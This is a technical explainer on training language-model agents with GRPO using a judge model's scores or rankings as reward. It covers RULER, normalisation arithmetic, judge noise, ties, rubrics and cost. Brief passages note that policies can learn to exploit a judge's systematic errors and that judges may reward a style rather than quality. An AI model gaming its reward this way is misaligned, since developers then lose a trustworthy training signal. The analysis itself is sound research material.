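# Ranking agent trajectories with a judge language model as a reward for reinforcement learning

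## Tasks without a checker, and learning from groups of attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, and increasingly to agents, which are language models that call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, over many steps before they hand in a result. A short program can compute the reward for some of an agent's tasks. When no such program exists, developers can let the agent attempt the same task several times, have a second language model (the judge) compare the attempts, and use the judge's scores or ranks as the rewards.

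A maths problem with one right answer is easy to check. A program called a verifier can extract the last line of the model's solution, compare it with the stored answer and return 1 or 0. Training on this output is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Even a crude check can work. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arithmetic verifier that checks only the final answer, so two quite different solutions can earn the same reward, and a code verifier that runs the generated program against tests.

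When a user asks an agent to plan a four-day trip with a small child on a fixed budget, a program can add up the prices, but it cannot tell whether the second day is too full or whether the plan suits this family. Two plans with nothing in common may also both be good. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents for travel planning and research reports, describes such tasks as having vast solution spaces and a correctness that is subjective and has several dimensions.

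A missing verifier stops training because each update needs a score for the attempt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes each update as essentially the product of two factors: a direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more likely, and a number for how good the attempt was. The model supplies the direction, but if nothing supplies the number, there is no way to determine whether to move along that direction or against it. A verifier for part of the task is not enough, since a program that checks only the budget trains the model only to keep to the budget.

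### Verifiers, reward models and judges

The language model in training is the policy: formally, a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the text so far. One complete attempt by the policy is a trajectory, or rollout. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = [z_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, z_K, a_K, o_K, y]$$

where each $z$ is a stretch of reasoning, each $a$ a tool call, each $o$ the tool's reply, and $y$ the final answer. Several trajectories that the same policy produces for the same task form a group.

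Reward can come from a verifier, a reward model or a judge. A verifier is a program or a fixed rule. A reward model is a language model with a different output layer, which gives a single number for each answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. A judge is a language model that developers steer through its prompt. It reads instructions, the task and one or more attempts, then writes an assessment. Usage varies, and NVIDIA counts reward models and judges as verifiers in a developer guide to reinforcement learning for agents. The distinction is useful because a program is exact about whatever it tests, whereas reward models and judges give estimates, with systematic errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

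Prompted judges grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the policy against that model. Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers began giving language models much the same instructions they had given human annotators, first to evaluate chatbots and then to produce preferences for training, a practice called AI feedback. According to Lambert, prompted judges have tended to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks built for reward models.

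What the judge looks for usually stands in a rubric, a set of written criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a common form. Each criterion $c_k$ has a weight $w_k$, the judge answers true or false for each one separately, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{1}[c_k \text{ true}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

A rubric for the family trip might give weight 3 to staying within budget, 2 to visiting museums only when they are open, and −2 to naming a hotel that does not exist. A plan that stays within budget but includes a closed museum and a nonexistent hotel then scores (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. The denominator is 5 because negative weights lower the sum but do not change the maximum. Zhang and colleagues' rubric also has criteria for the logic of the reasoning and the precision of the tool calls.

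When a program can check a task, it seems to be a better choice than a judge model. *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, compared both methods with human annotators on 120 completed tasks, using the same checklist for each. The hard-coded verifier agreed with the humans on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The gap was narrower on individual checklist items, where the verifier agreed 97.3 per cent of the time and the judge 92.2 per cent, presumably because one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The judge worked from screenshots, while the verifier could inspect the application's state directly. The comparison favours the verifier because desktop tasks leave an end state that a program can check, unlike tasks such as planning a holiday.

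### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the work on judge rewards feeds them into one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect from each point in a text, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it and takes the expectation from the group itself:

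1. The current policy attempts the same task $G$ times. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.
2. A verifier, reward model or judge gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each $r_i$.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which yields the advantage $A_i$.
5. It updates the policy so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

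Steps 3 and 4 make up the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

For example, four attempts with rewards (1, 0, 1, 0) have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are (1, −1, 1, −1). Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to ±0.87. The difference is harmless here, but *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.

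Two devices keep step 5 from going too far. The first is clipping. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the attempts. The algorithm maximises, averaged over tokens and attempts,

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where clip holds $\rho$ between the two bounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 in a good attempt brings no further gain once it passes 0.12, and in a bad attempt the incentive to suppress it ends at 0.08. Mao and colleagues point out that this removes an incentive and sets no hard limit on the change in parameters. They also note that $\rho$ equals 1 as long as the policy has not yet moved. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so clipping can have had little to do there.

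The other device penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a coefficient of 0.04. According to Lambert, many later projects that train on verifiable rewards have switched it off.

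*DeepSeekMath* used this recipe to raise a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH benchmark. Its rewards came from a trained reward model, even though maths answers can be checked, so GRPO never depended on verifiers. The paper presents group comparison as well suited to reward models, because they typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

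### What the group cancels out

Suppose that a judge is harsh, or marks out of 10 where another marks out of 1. Write the new rewards as $r_i' = c\,r_i + b$, with $c$ positive and both constants the same for the whole group. The mean becomes $c\bar r + b$ and the standard deviation $cs$, so

$$A_i' = \frac{(c\,r_i + b) - (c\,\bar r + b)}{c\,s} = \frac{c\,(r_i - \bar r)}{c\,s} = A_i$$

Rewards of (7, 5, 7, 5) therefore train the policy exactly as (1, 0, 1, 0) would. The judge's scores must be consistent within a group, but they need not be calibrated to an absolute scale. Because GRPO keeps the drift penalty outside the reward, rescaling the scores also does not change the balance between reward and penalty.

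The cancellation fails if the judge scores each attempt in a separate call and is harsher in some calls than in others, because the attempts then have no common $b$ to subtract. Normalisation also preserves the relative spacing of the rewards. Rewards of (0, 0.5, 1) give the middle attempt an advantage of zero. Rewards of (0, 0.25, 1) rank the attempts in the same order but give the middle one an advantage of −0.39, so training discourages it.

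When all the attempts in a group get the same reward, such as four scores of 1 or four scores of 0, every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Mao and colleagues set the advantages to zero in that case. The version in *OR Else* adds a small positive constant to the denominator, which also gives advantages of zero. When the spread is tiny and mostly judge noise, the constant also keeps the division from amplifying it as much, though it makes the scale invariance very slightly inexact. With either method, the model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, and the compute used on it is wasted. NVIDIA's advice to use reinforcement learning where a model sometimes succeeds, but not reliably, is consistent with this.

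A judge can restore differences in score within such groups. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that fix software, a domain that already has a verifier. The policy also acts as the judge, comparing pairs of attempts with the same test outcome. It picks the failed attempt that made more useful progress towards a solution, and compares successful attempts on whether the agent worked efficiently, made a targeted fix and verified the result. A limit on the size of the judge's adjustment preserves the distinction between passing and failing.

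Groups with very little spread in reward raise a related problem. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9, while each failure gets −0.13. A variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives more weight to tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The lone success then gets 0.98. Lambert sees this as a drawback, since a task with one success in many tries may be the most useful to learn from. With Dr. GRPO, adding a constant to every reward still leaves the advantages unchanged, but multiplying the rewards changes them, so with a judge it would again matter whether marks were out of 1 or out of 10.

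The formula does not test whether the rewards mean anything. Mao and colleagues replaced the verifier with coin flips and trained an early mid-training checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 on its own stored attempts. Over 16 runs, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, from 13.5 per cent. An earlier checkpoint, given the same attempts and coin flips, gained 2.9 points. Their explanation is that random updates can bring out abilities that a model already has but does not fully use. So a better score after training with a judge is weak evidence that the judge's scores carried information, unless the same starting model did worse with some other reward.

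### One reward for a long attempt

GRPO works in much the same way whether an attempt is a single answer or a trajectory with fifty tool calls. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the one change that agents require, which is to update only on the tokens that the policy wrote and skip the tools' replies. In the basic set-up, the policy receives a single reward after the trajectory ends, and every token it wrote gets the same advantage.

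This makes it hard to credit single steps. Suppose the trip planner took thirty steps, step 4 found the only ferry on the right day, and step 19 needlessly repeated an earlier search. If the plan beats the rest of its group, training reinforces both steps equally. If it loses because of a bad hotel, training discourages the ferry search along with everything else. Over many groups, useful steps should appear more often in winning attempts and some of the error averages out, but that takes many trajectories. The compute time they require grows with the size of the group, the number of steps and the time per step. In machine learning engineering, a single execution of code averaged nearly 200 seconds on standard problems. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to under 15 seconds by building miniature datasets.

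One remedy is to reward steps separately. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a reward model that scores each step of a solution, and gave every token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. In open-ended tasks, though, an intermediate step can be as hard to check as the final answer. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead have the judge name the winner's pivotal steps whenever it compares two trajectories. Those steps receive up to twice the advantage of the others when the trajectory's advantage is positive. When it is negative, all steps receive the same advantage. The method relies on the judge to identify the steps that made the winner better, which is arguably harder than choosing the better of two plans.

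## Scoring a whole group in one judge call

The simplest way to turn a judge's opinion into rewards is to put a whole group of trajectories into one prompt and ask the judge to score each one. *RULER* (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards) works this way. The start-up OpenPipe released it in July 2025 as part of ART, an open-source library for training agents with GRPO. Weights & Biases, which sells machine learning tools, now offers it in a hosted training service, according to the company's *RULER* page.

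RULER's appeal is that the developer doesn't have to write a reward function. In *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*, Hilton, Corbitt and colleagues (2025) compared more than fifty lines of scoring code with the single line that calls RULER. OpenPipe's co-founder Kyle Corbitt, posting as kcorbitt in *Show HN* on Hacker News, argued that reinforcement learning had spread slowly outside the leading laboratories because building a reward function requires labelled data or expert knowledge. He also reported that models trained with RULER beat those trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks.

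### What the judge receives and returns

The policy first attempts one task N times. In ART, the developer's own code runs the agent, usually making several attempts in parallel, while a server with a GPU generates the policy's replies. ART stores the system, user and assistant messages from each attempt as a trajectory. Normally the developer's code assigns a reward when each attempt ends. RULER assigns rewards only after the whole group has finished, because the judge's input must include every attempt.

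The trajectories in a group open with the same messages, at least the system prompt and the user's request, so RULER then keeps only one copy of this shared opening. The judge needs that copy because it works out the agent's goal from the system prompt, the same text that instructs the policy. OpenPipe therefore advises developers to describe clearly in the system prompt what the agent should do. If the trip planner's system prompt never mentions a budget, and the user doesn't either, the judge has little reason to mark down an expensive plan.

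The judge also gets instructions and a rubric. Weights & Biases publicly hosts a log from a 2025 workshop in London, and the log contains a prompt for group scoring. RULER is not named in the log, but the prompt sets the same task. Its system message states that all the trajectories had the same goal and instructs the judge to score each one between 0 and 1, taking into account the judge's own view of what the goal was. The only grading criterion follows, and it is evidently a joke: the more evil a trajectory sounds, and the longer its evil parts, the higher the score. The numbered trajectories come next. Apart from the criterion, the system message would suit any task, so a developer can change what the policy learns by rewriting that one line.

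RULER has a default rubric that OpenPipe considers good enough for most tasks, but developers can replace it. The sample replacement in the documentation has three criteria: prefer concise and clear responses, penalize emojis and informal language, and reward cited sources.

The judge returns a structured list containing each trajectory's number, a short explanation and a score from 0 to 1. The explanation comes before the score so that the judge has its reasons in context when it generates the score. GRPO uses the scores directly as the rewards $r_i$. The explanations aren't used in training, but are logged so that a developer can check what the judge is rewarding.

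In this procedure, the judge works from text alone. It cannot visit a booking site, so it can catch an invented hotel only if the trajectories or the judge's training data contain evidence that the hotel is fake.

### From scores to advantages

OpenPipe illustrates RULER with three replies to a request for a joke about computers. The judge gives 0.9 to a joke that computers never get invited to parties because they always crash, 0.5 to a joke that a computer that doesn't work is called "Broken", and 0.1 to a reply that says Rayleigh scattering makes the sky blue.

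The mean is 0.5, so the replies lie 0.4 above it, exactly on it and 0.4 below it. The standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.4^2 + 0^2 + (-0.4)^2}{3}} \approx 0.327$$

and dividing by it gives advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training makes the first joke more likely and the remark about the sky less likely. The reward gives it no push in either direction on the second joke.

The score of the second joke could have been anything between 0.1 and 0.9 without changing the order. The advantages, though, depend on where it falls:

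| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.85, 0.1 | 0.77, 0.64, −1.41 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.9, 0.15, 0.1 | 1.41, −0.64, −0.77 |

If the second joke scores 0.85, training encourages it almost as strongly as the first joke. If it scores 0.15, training discourages it almost as strongly as the remark about the sky. The first joke scores 0.9 in every row, but its advantage is almost twice as large in the last row as in the first row.

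GRPO therefore depends on the gaps between scores within a group as well as their order, so the claim in OpenPipe's documentation that only the relative rankings matter is wrong. Corbitt is more accurate in his announcement, where he writes that GRPO depends on relative scores within groups.

The gaps between scores may not mean anything. A judge that gives a mediocre joke 0.5 may have just picked a round number halfway between good and bad, but GRPO uses that number as if it were a careful measurement. One response is to train on the order alone. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for training agents that use tools, includes a mode that does this. Its judge sees all the trajectories in one prompt and must put them in a strict ranking, which the paper calls a better signal for GRPO.

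A strict ranking has its own drawback because it doesn't allow ties. If four trajectories received rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 by rank, their advantages would always be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the trajectories were practically the same. A judge that gives scores can at least give equal attempts the same score, and if the whole group gets the same score, GRPO makes no update from it.

Scores prevent this only if the judge gives equal marks. If the three jokes had received 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, the advantages would again be about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A gap of 0.02 might well change if the judge ran again, but normalisation gives it the same weight as the gap between a joke and a remark about the sky.

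### Group size, judge and failed calls

OpenPipe recommends 4 to 8 trajectories per group to balance diversity and cost, and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge. But it also suggests, in its troubleshooting notes, using a larger group when the rankings are inconsistent. A developer can follow both pieces of advice by increasing the group size from 4 to at most 8. OpenPipe gives no measurements to support either piece of advice.

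A larger group does give GRPO a steadier mean to compare each attempt with, since the mean of 8 attempts has about 0.7 times the random error of the mean of 4. But it does not make the judge more consistent. If a judge orders the same four trajectories differently each time it runs, adding four more gives it more text to tell apart. The troubleshooting notes also suggest a more capable judge and more specific criteria, which seem better suited to that problem.

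Judging the whole group in one call limits its size, which is a real drawback. *DeepSeekMath* could use 64 attempts per question because its reward model scored each answer separately. If 64 trajectories were split among eight judge calls, their scores would not be directly comparable, because the judge may be harsher in some calls than in others. Normalising each set of eight separately solves that problem, but the best trajectory in a weak set is then reinforced as strongly as the best in a strong set.

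A developer could also run the judge several times on one group, shuffling the trajectories each time, and average the scores. This would reduce the noise and any effect of the trajectories' order in the prompt. When a reader asked about order, Corbitt mentioned repeated judging in different orders as a possibility and said that RULER did not do this. Each additional run costs as much as the original call.

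RULER accepts any judge model available through LiteLLM, a library that connects to many providers and to locally hosted models. Most examples in the documentation use OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, but OpenPipe says cheaper judges such as the open model Qwen3 32B often work well. Developers can also set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and the maximum length of its reply. If that limit is too low, the reply would end before the judge had scored the last trajectories.

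RULER caches the judge's replies on disk, which avoids a second charge for the same call when a training run crashes and restarts. A developer who wants to measure how much the judge's scores vary has to bypass the cache, because otherwise the second run will return the same scores as the first.

When a judge call fails, RULER can either stop the program or drop the group, and OpenPipe recommends dropping the group in production. This wastes every trajectory in the group, whereas a failure with one call per trajectory would lose only one. Random failures do little other harm. But calls may fail more often for long trajectories, for example because the group no longer fits into the judge's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Training would then tend to skip the tasks that need the most steps. A developer who looked only at the remaining groups would not notice this,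 but counting the dropped groups by task would reveal it.

OpenPipe also lists uniformly low scores as a problem, and advises developers to check that the system prompt defines the task and that the agent is attempting it. Low scores alone do no harm in GRPO, but they can be a sign that the judge has misunderstood the task or that the scores are all bunched near zero.

### Adding a reward from a program

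A program can often check part of a task, such as the total price of a trip. OpenPipe considers such checks seldom necessary, but RULER supports them. If the developer's code assigns rewards before RULER runs, RULER keeps them under a separate name, and the developer can add them to the judge's scores with one line of code.

Suppose the judge gives four trip plans 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. A program then adds 1 to each plan that stays within the budget, which only the second and third do:

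| Plan | Judge's score | Budget check | Sum | Advantage from judge alone | Advantage from sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.09 | −0.42 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.22 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.53 | −1.43 |

Training now discourages plan A because it is over budget, even though the judge ranked it first. The developer may want this, but the result depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 0.1 instead of 1, plan A would keep a positive advantage.

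The scale of the judge's scores makes no difference when the judge is the only source of reward, but it matters when rewards are added together, because a judge that uses only a narrow band of scores has less influence on the sum. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on training models to write plans that an executor then carries out, proves the limiting case for a reward that combines a judge's score with success in execution. If the judge gives every attempt at a problem the same score, the expected reward ranks the attempts only by how likely they are to succeed in execution. Developers who combine rewards would do well to check how much each one varies within typical groups before choosing the weights.

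### What a training step costs

The judge has to read every trajectory, and agents' trajectories are long. OpenPipe does not publish token counts for RULER, but a rough estimate is easy to make. Assume that one training step covers 16 tasks with 8 attempts each. Every trajectory begins with 1,000 tokens that it shares with its group and continues with 8,000 tokens of its own, and the judge's instructions and rubric take up another 300. The input for one call is then

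$$300 + 1{,}000 + 8 \times 8{,}000 = 65{,}300 \text{ tokens}$$

and the 16 calls add up to about 1.04 million. Removing the repeated openings saves 7,000 tokens per call, or roughly 10 per cent. If each explanation and score takes 80 tokens, the judge writes about 10,000 tokens per step. A judge that reasons for 2,000 tokens before it answers writes another 32,000.

At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, the step costs between $1.09 and $1.21, and a run of 100 steps around $110 to $120. The judge's price affects the cost far more than any saving on the prompt, so OpenPipe advises people with high bills to use a cheaper judge or smaller groups.

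With the same assumptions, group scoring is only slightly cheaper than judging each trajectory in its own call:

| Way of judging | Calls per step | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| One call per group | 16 | 1.04 million |
| One call per trajectory | 128 | 1.19 million |
| One call per trajectory and criterion (10 criteria) | 1,280 | 11.9 million |

Judging each trajectory separately repeats only the instructions and the shared opening, which are short compared with the trajectory. The last row corresponds to the method in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), in which the judge checks each rubric criterion in a separate call. According to the paper, these calls can easily run in parallel. The estimate for that row assumes that the provider charges full price for the trajectory in every call, so it would be considerably lower with a provider that charges less for repeated input.

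Group scoring uses relatively little compute because the judge reads each trajectory only once. If it compared every pair in a group of eight, it would read each one seven times. But group scoring needs a long prompt, so the judge's context window limits the size of the group. A judge with a window of 128,000 tokens could take at most 15 of these trajectories, or 4 if each were 30,000 tokens long.

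Waiting for the judge also slows training. *AgentTune* keeps its judge mainly for evaluation on held-out tasks, on the grounds that an API call for every rollout in GRPO would add a lot of delay for a small gain in signal. It offers a small text-classification model for scoring inside the training loop instead. The objection is weaker for RULER, which makes one call per group. ART can also judge each group as it comes in, so much of the judging can overlap with rollouts still running. The judge call may add little to the total time when the agent spends minutes on tool calls, but it could take longer than the attempts themselves when the policy writes short answers.

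### No absolute standard

Suppose all four attempts at a trip plan are bad. Each includes a closed museum and a hotel that does not exist, and the judge gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. For an easier trip, the policy writes four excellent plans, which get 0.95, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.75. The advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 in both groups, so training pushes the policy towards the least bad of the poor plans as strongly as towards the best of the excellent ones.

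A better-calibrated judge would not change this. The judge in the example correctly gave the first group low marks, but GRPO removed that information when it subtracted the mean. A programmatic check for nonexistent hotels does not help with this group either if GRPO normalises the summed reward, because all four plans fail and get the same penalty.

A pass-or-fail verifier alone would have given all four plans 0, and the policy would have learned nothing from them. It is not obvious whether ranking failed plans is better. If the least bad plan gets the ferry times right, reinforcing it helps a policy that can't yet do the task make progress. But failed attempts may differ mainly in ways that have little to do with the task. If all three replies to the request for a joke had been remarks about the sky, one would probably still have ranked first, perhaps for its friendlier tone, and training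 would have reinforced it even though it wasn't a joke.

Scores from different groups are not comparable either. The judge gave the joke about the broken computer 0.5 when it appeared next to a better joke and a reply with no joke. It might have given the same joke 0.9 next to two replies with no joke. The average score over a training run is therefore a poor measure of progress. It can stay near 0.5 while the policy improves, because the judge compares each attempt with others from the same improving policy. It can also rise because the judge gives higher scores to a style that the policy has picked up.

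Developers therefore need another way to tell whether training works. In ModelScope's *trinity.common.workflows.math_ruler_workflow* module, which adapts RULER for maths problems, the policy trains on RULER's scores, while a separate maths function calculates what the documentation calls a golden reward, which isn't used in training. Developers can use the golden reward to check whether the solutions the judge scores highly are also correct, but only for tasks where a program can tell. For trip plans, one option is to put attempts from an early and a late version of the policy into the same judge call, without labelling which is which, and count how often the late version scores higher. This would measure the judge's preference, but developers would still need people, or a check on the facts, to establish that any of the plans were good enough to use.

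## Is comparing attempts easier than scoring them?

Developers can also use pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores each trajectory in a separate call without seeing the others. In the ArenaRL paper, Zhang and colleagues argue for comparing attempts instead. Their argument comes down to four claims:

1. Judges compare attempts more reliably than they score them.
2. GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so it doesn't need absolute scores.
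3. As the policy improves, its attempts become more alike and their pointwise scores crowd together.
4. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when scores crowd together it magnifies the judge's noise.

The two claims about GRPO follow from its formula, although the one about noise needs a qualification. The claims about judges and policies are empirical, and the evidence for them is mixed.

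### How scores crowd together

Zhang and colleagues use the term "discrimination collapse" for when the pointwise scores in a group are so close together that the judge's noise outweighs the real differences. In their account, after a policy has trained for a while, its trajectories are all fairly good, and the judge scores them all between, say, 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The judge's scores also vary from one run to the next, and features such as length affect them.

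During training, a policy produced a group of trajectories for one query. The judge scored every trajectory once, then scored each one repeatedly. The standard deviation of the single scores across the group was about as large as the variation in repeated scores of the same trajectory.

That is worse than it sounds, because the scores from the single round already contain noise, so their variance is roughly the true variance plus the noise variance. If the noise's standard deviation were 80 per cent of the group's, true quality would account for only 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of the variance, and if the two standard deviations were equal, it would account for none. Measurements on a single query can establish only that the collapse happens. Showing that it gets worse as the policy improves would require repeating the measurement on many queries at several stages of training.

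A judge that is too lenient can also give most attempts the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough*, the paper on training a model to write plans for an executor, tested this by replacing its trained reward model with a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same rubric. The judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 plans. If those top scores were spread at random, about 69 per cent of groups of eight would contain only top scores, and the judge's scores would give GRPO no way to tell the plans in those groups apart.

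The judge gave top marks to 95.5 per cent of the plans, which seems far too generous. The policy's skill is unlikely to explain this, since only about half of the programs written from its plans passed their tests on the paper's benchmarks, though a sound plan can still lead to a faulty program. Policies trained with this judge averaged about 51.5 per cent on the code benchmarks, compared with 52.3 per cent for training on test results alone and 54.9 per cent with the trained reward model.

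The reward model also scored each plan on its own. It was trained on groups of one good plan and several deliberately damaged versions, and part of its training objective was to score the good plan higher. On held-out maths problems, it scored the good solution above a damaged one in 99 per cent of pairs. Real attempts are probably harder to tell apart than a good solution and a damaged one. Even so, the result suggests that a model trained on comparisons can make fine distinctions when it scores one attempt at a time.

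Whether comparing attempts helps depends on why their scores are close. If the attempts are equally good, no way of judging can find a difference in quality, and a judge forced to pick a winner will do so on irrelevant grounds. If the attempts differ in quality but the judge's scores don't show it, a comparison may help, but so may a finer scale or a better judge.

### What noise does to the advantages

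Suppose that the true quality of the attempts in a group has a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the judge adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality is

$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.05^2} = \frac{0.0004}{0.0029} \approx 0.14$$

and the correlation between scores and true quality is the square root of that share, about 0.37. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the scores put two randomly chosen attempts in the right order about 62 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

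Earlier in training, the attempts might have a true spread of 0.15. With the same noise, 90 per cent of the variance would be signal, the correlation would be 0.95, and the scores would order 90 per cent of pairs correctly. The scores order fewer pairs correctly in the later group because the attempts are closer in quality, not because the judge is worse.

GRPO divides the scores in the early group by about 0.158 and those in the later group by about 0.054, so the advantages are equally large in both. In the later group, a typical error of 0.05 changes an attempt's advantage by 0.93, while a true lead of 0.02 changes it by 0.37. GRPO therefore updates the policy as strongly on the later group, where the score differences are mostly noise, as on the early group, where they mostly reflect real differences between attempts.

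However, the division doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise within a group, since it scales both by the same factor. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, would get equally poor information from the later group but give it less weight. The three jokes that scored 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 in a single group call show that comparing attempts doesn't avoid the problem either. The magnification is a reason to reduce noise or drop the division, whether the judge scores attempts separately or compares them.

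Comparison could reduce the noise if much of it comes from the judge being harsher in some calls than in others. Suppose this variation in harshness has a standard deviation of 0.04, and the judge's errors about particular trajectories have a standard deviation of 0.03. Together they produce the noise of 0.05, because 0.04² + 0.03² = 0.05². When a single call judges the whole group, the same harshness applies to every trajectory, so it cancels out and only the 0.03 remains.

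Averaging several pointwise scores also reduces noise. Eight independent scores per trajectory would reduce it from 0.05 to about 0.018. The table shows what each method would achieve in this example:

| Method | True spread | Remaining noise | Signal share of variance | Correlation with quality | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pointwise score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.37 | 62% |
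| One call for the group | 0.02 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.55 | 69% |
| Average of eight pointwise scores | 0.02 | 0.018 | 56% | 0.75 | 77% |

Averaging eight scores per trajectory does best here, but it also takes the most compute, because the judge reads every trajectory eight times. Comparing every pair takes nearly as much, so a fair test of pairwise comparison would use several pointwise scores per trajectory as the baseline. Averaging only reduces errors that vary from run to run, so it doesn't help if the judge overrates the same long-winded plan every time.

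The figures for harshness are invented, and the repeated scoring in the ArenaRL paper doesn't separate the two kinds of noise. If most of the noise comes from misreading individual trajectories, putting them in one prompt helps little.

### Finer scores as an alternative

Some ties happen because the judge has too few scores to choose from. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and the judge answers true or false to each, an attempt can get only six totals. If the judge rates each criterion from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, it can get 51.

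*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared these two formats for questions in medicine and science. The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on groups of eight answers. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on four test sets, giving 16 matched comparisons between the formats.

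The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged across groups. If six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6 per cent. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight training set-ups and the uniformity rate in seven of them.

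The policies trained on ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence on its own, because a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses about 23 per cent of the time. The result depended on the judge, as ratings did better in seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of the eight with the smaller judge. Many of the differences were small. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 0.557 to 0.589 on one set of science questions but only from 0.321 to 0.326 on one of the medical sets.

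More accurate judgments did not always train better policies. The researchers measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true/false verdicts in all four of its set-ups, yet its ratings nearly always trained the better policy. The smaller judge was more accurate with ratings in three set-ups, but its ratings usually trained the worse policy.

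One explanation is that the accuracy measure treats each verdict as right or wrong, whereas GRPO relies on differences in reward among eight similar answers. A judge that correctly marks a criterion as met in all eight is perfectly accurate on that criterion, but its verdicts don't help separate the answers. Ratings were also finer-grained than verdicts and, in seven of eight set-ups, more repeatable. But accuracy was measured against a vote among language models, which may explain some of the apparent mismatch.

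Judges that wrote their verdict before their critique trained the best or joint best policy in 12 of 16 cases. The advantage was clearest with the smaller judge, perhaps because a mistaken critique can lead a weak model to a mistaken verdict. In RULER, the judge writes its explanation first. That order may still be right for a strong judge comparing several long trajectories, which this experiment did not test.

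The study also tried putting all the criteria for one answer into a single call. This increased the tie rate in seven of eight set-ups, reduced accuracy in seven of eight, and led to better policies in only six of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially on the early and middle criteria. These calls contained many criteria and one answer, whereas a group call contains many answers, but the result is still a reason to check whether a small judge can handle a prompt with many items to judge.

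Scoring answers one at a time can reveal a good deal about attempts by the same policy. In another part of the study, the judges scored up to 40 answers to each question and chose the highest-scoring one. The chosen answer beat a single answer by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. These policies were not in training, so their answers probably varied more than those of a policy late in training.

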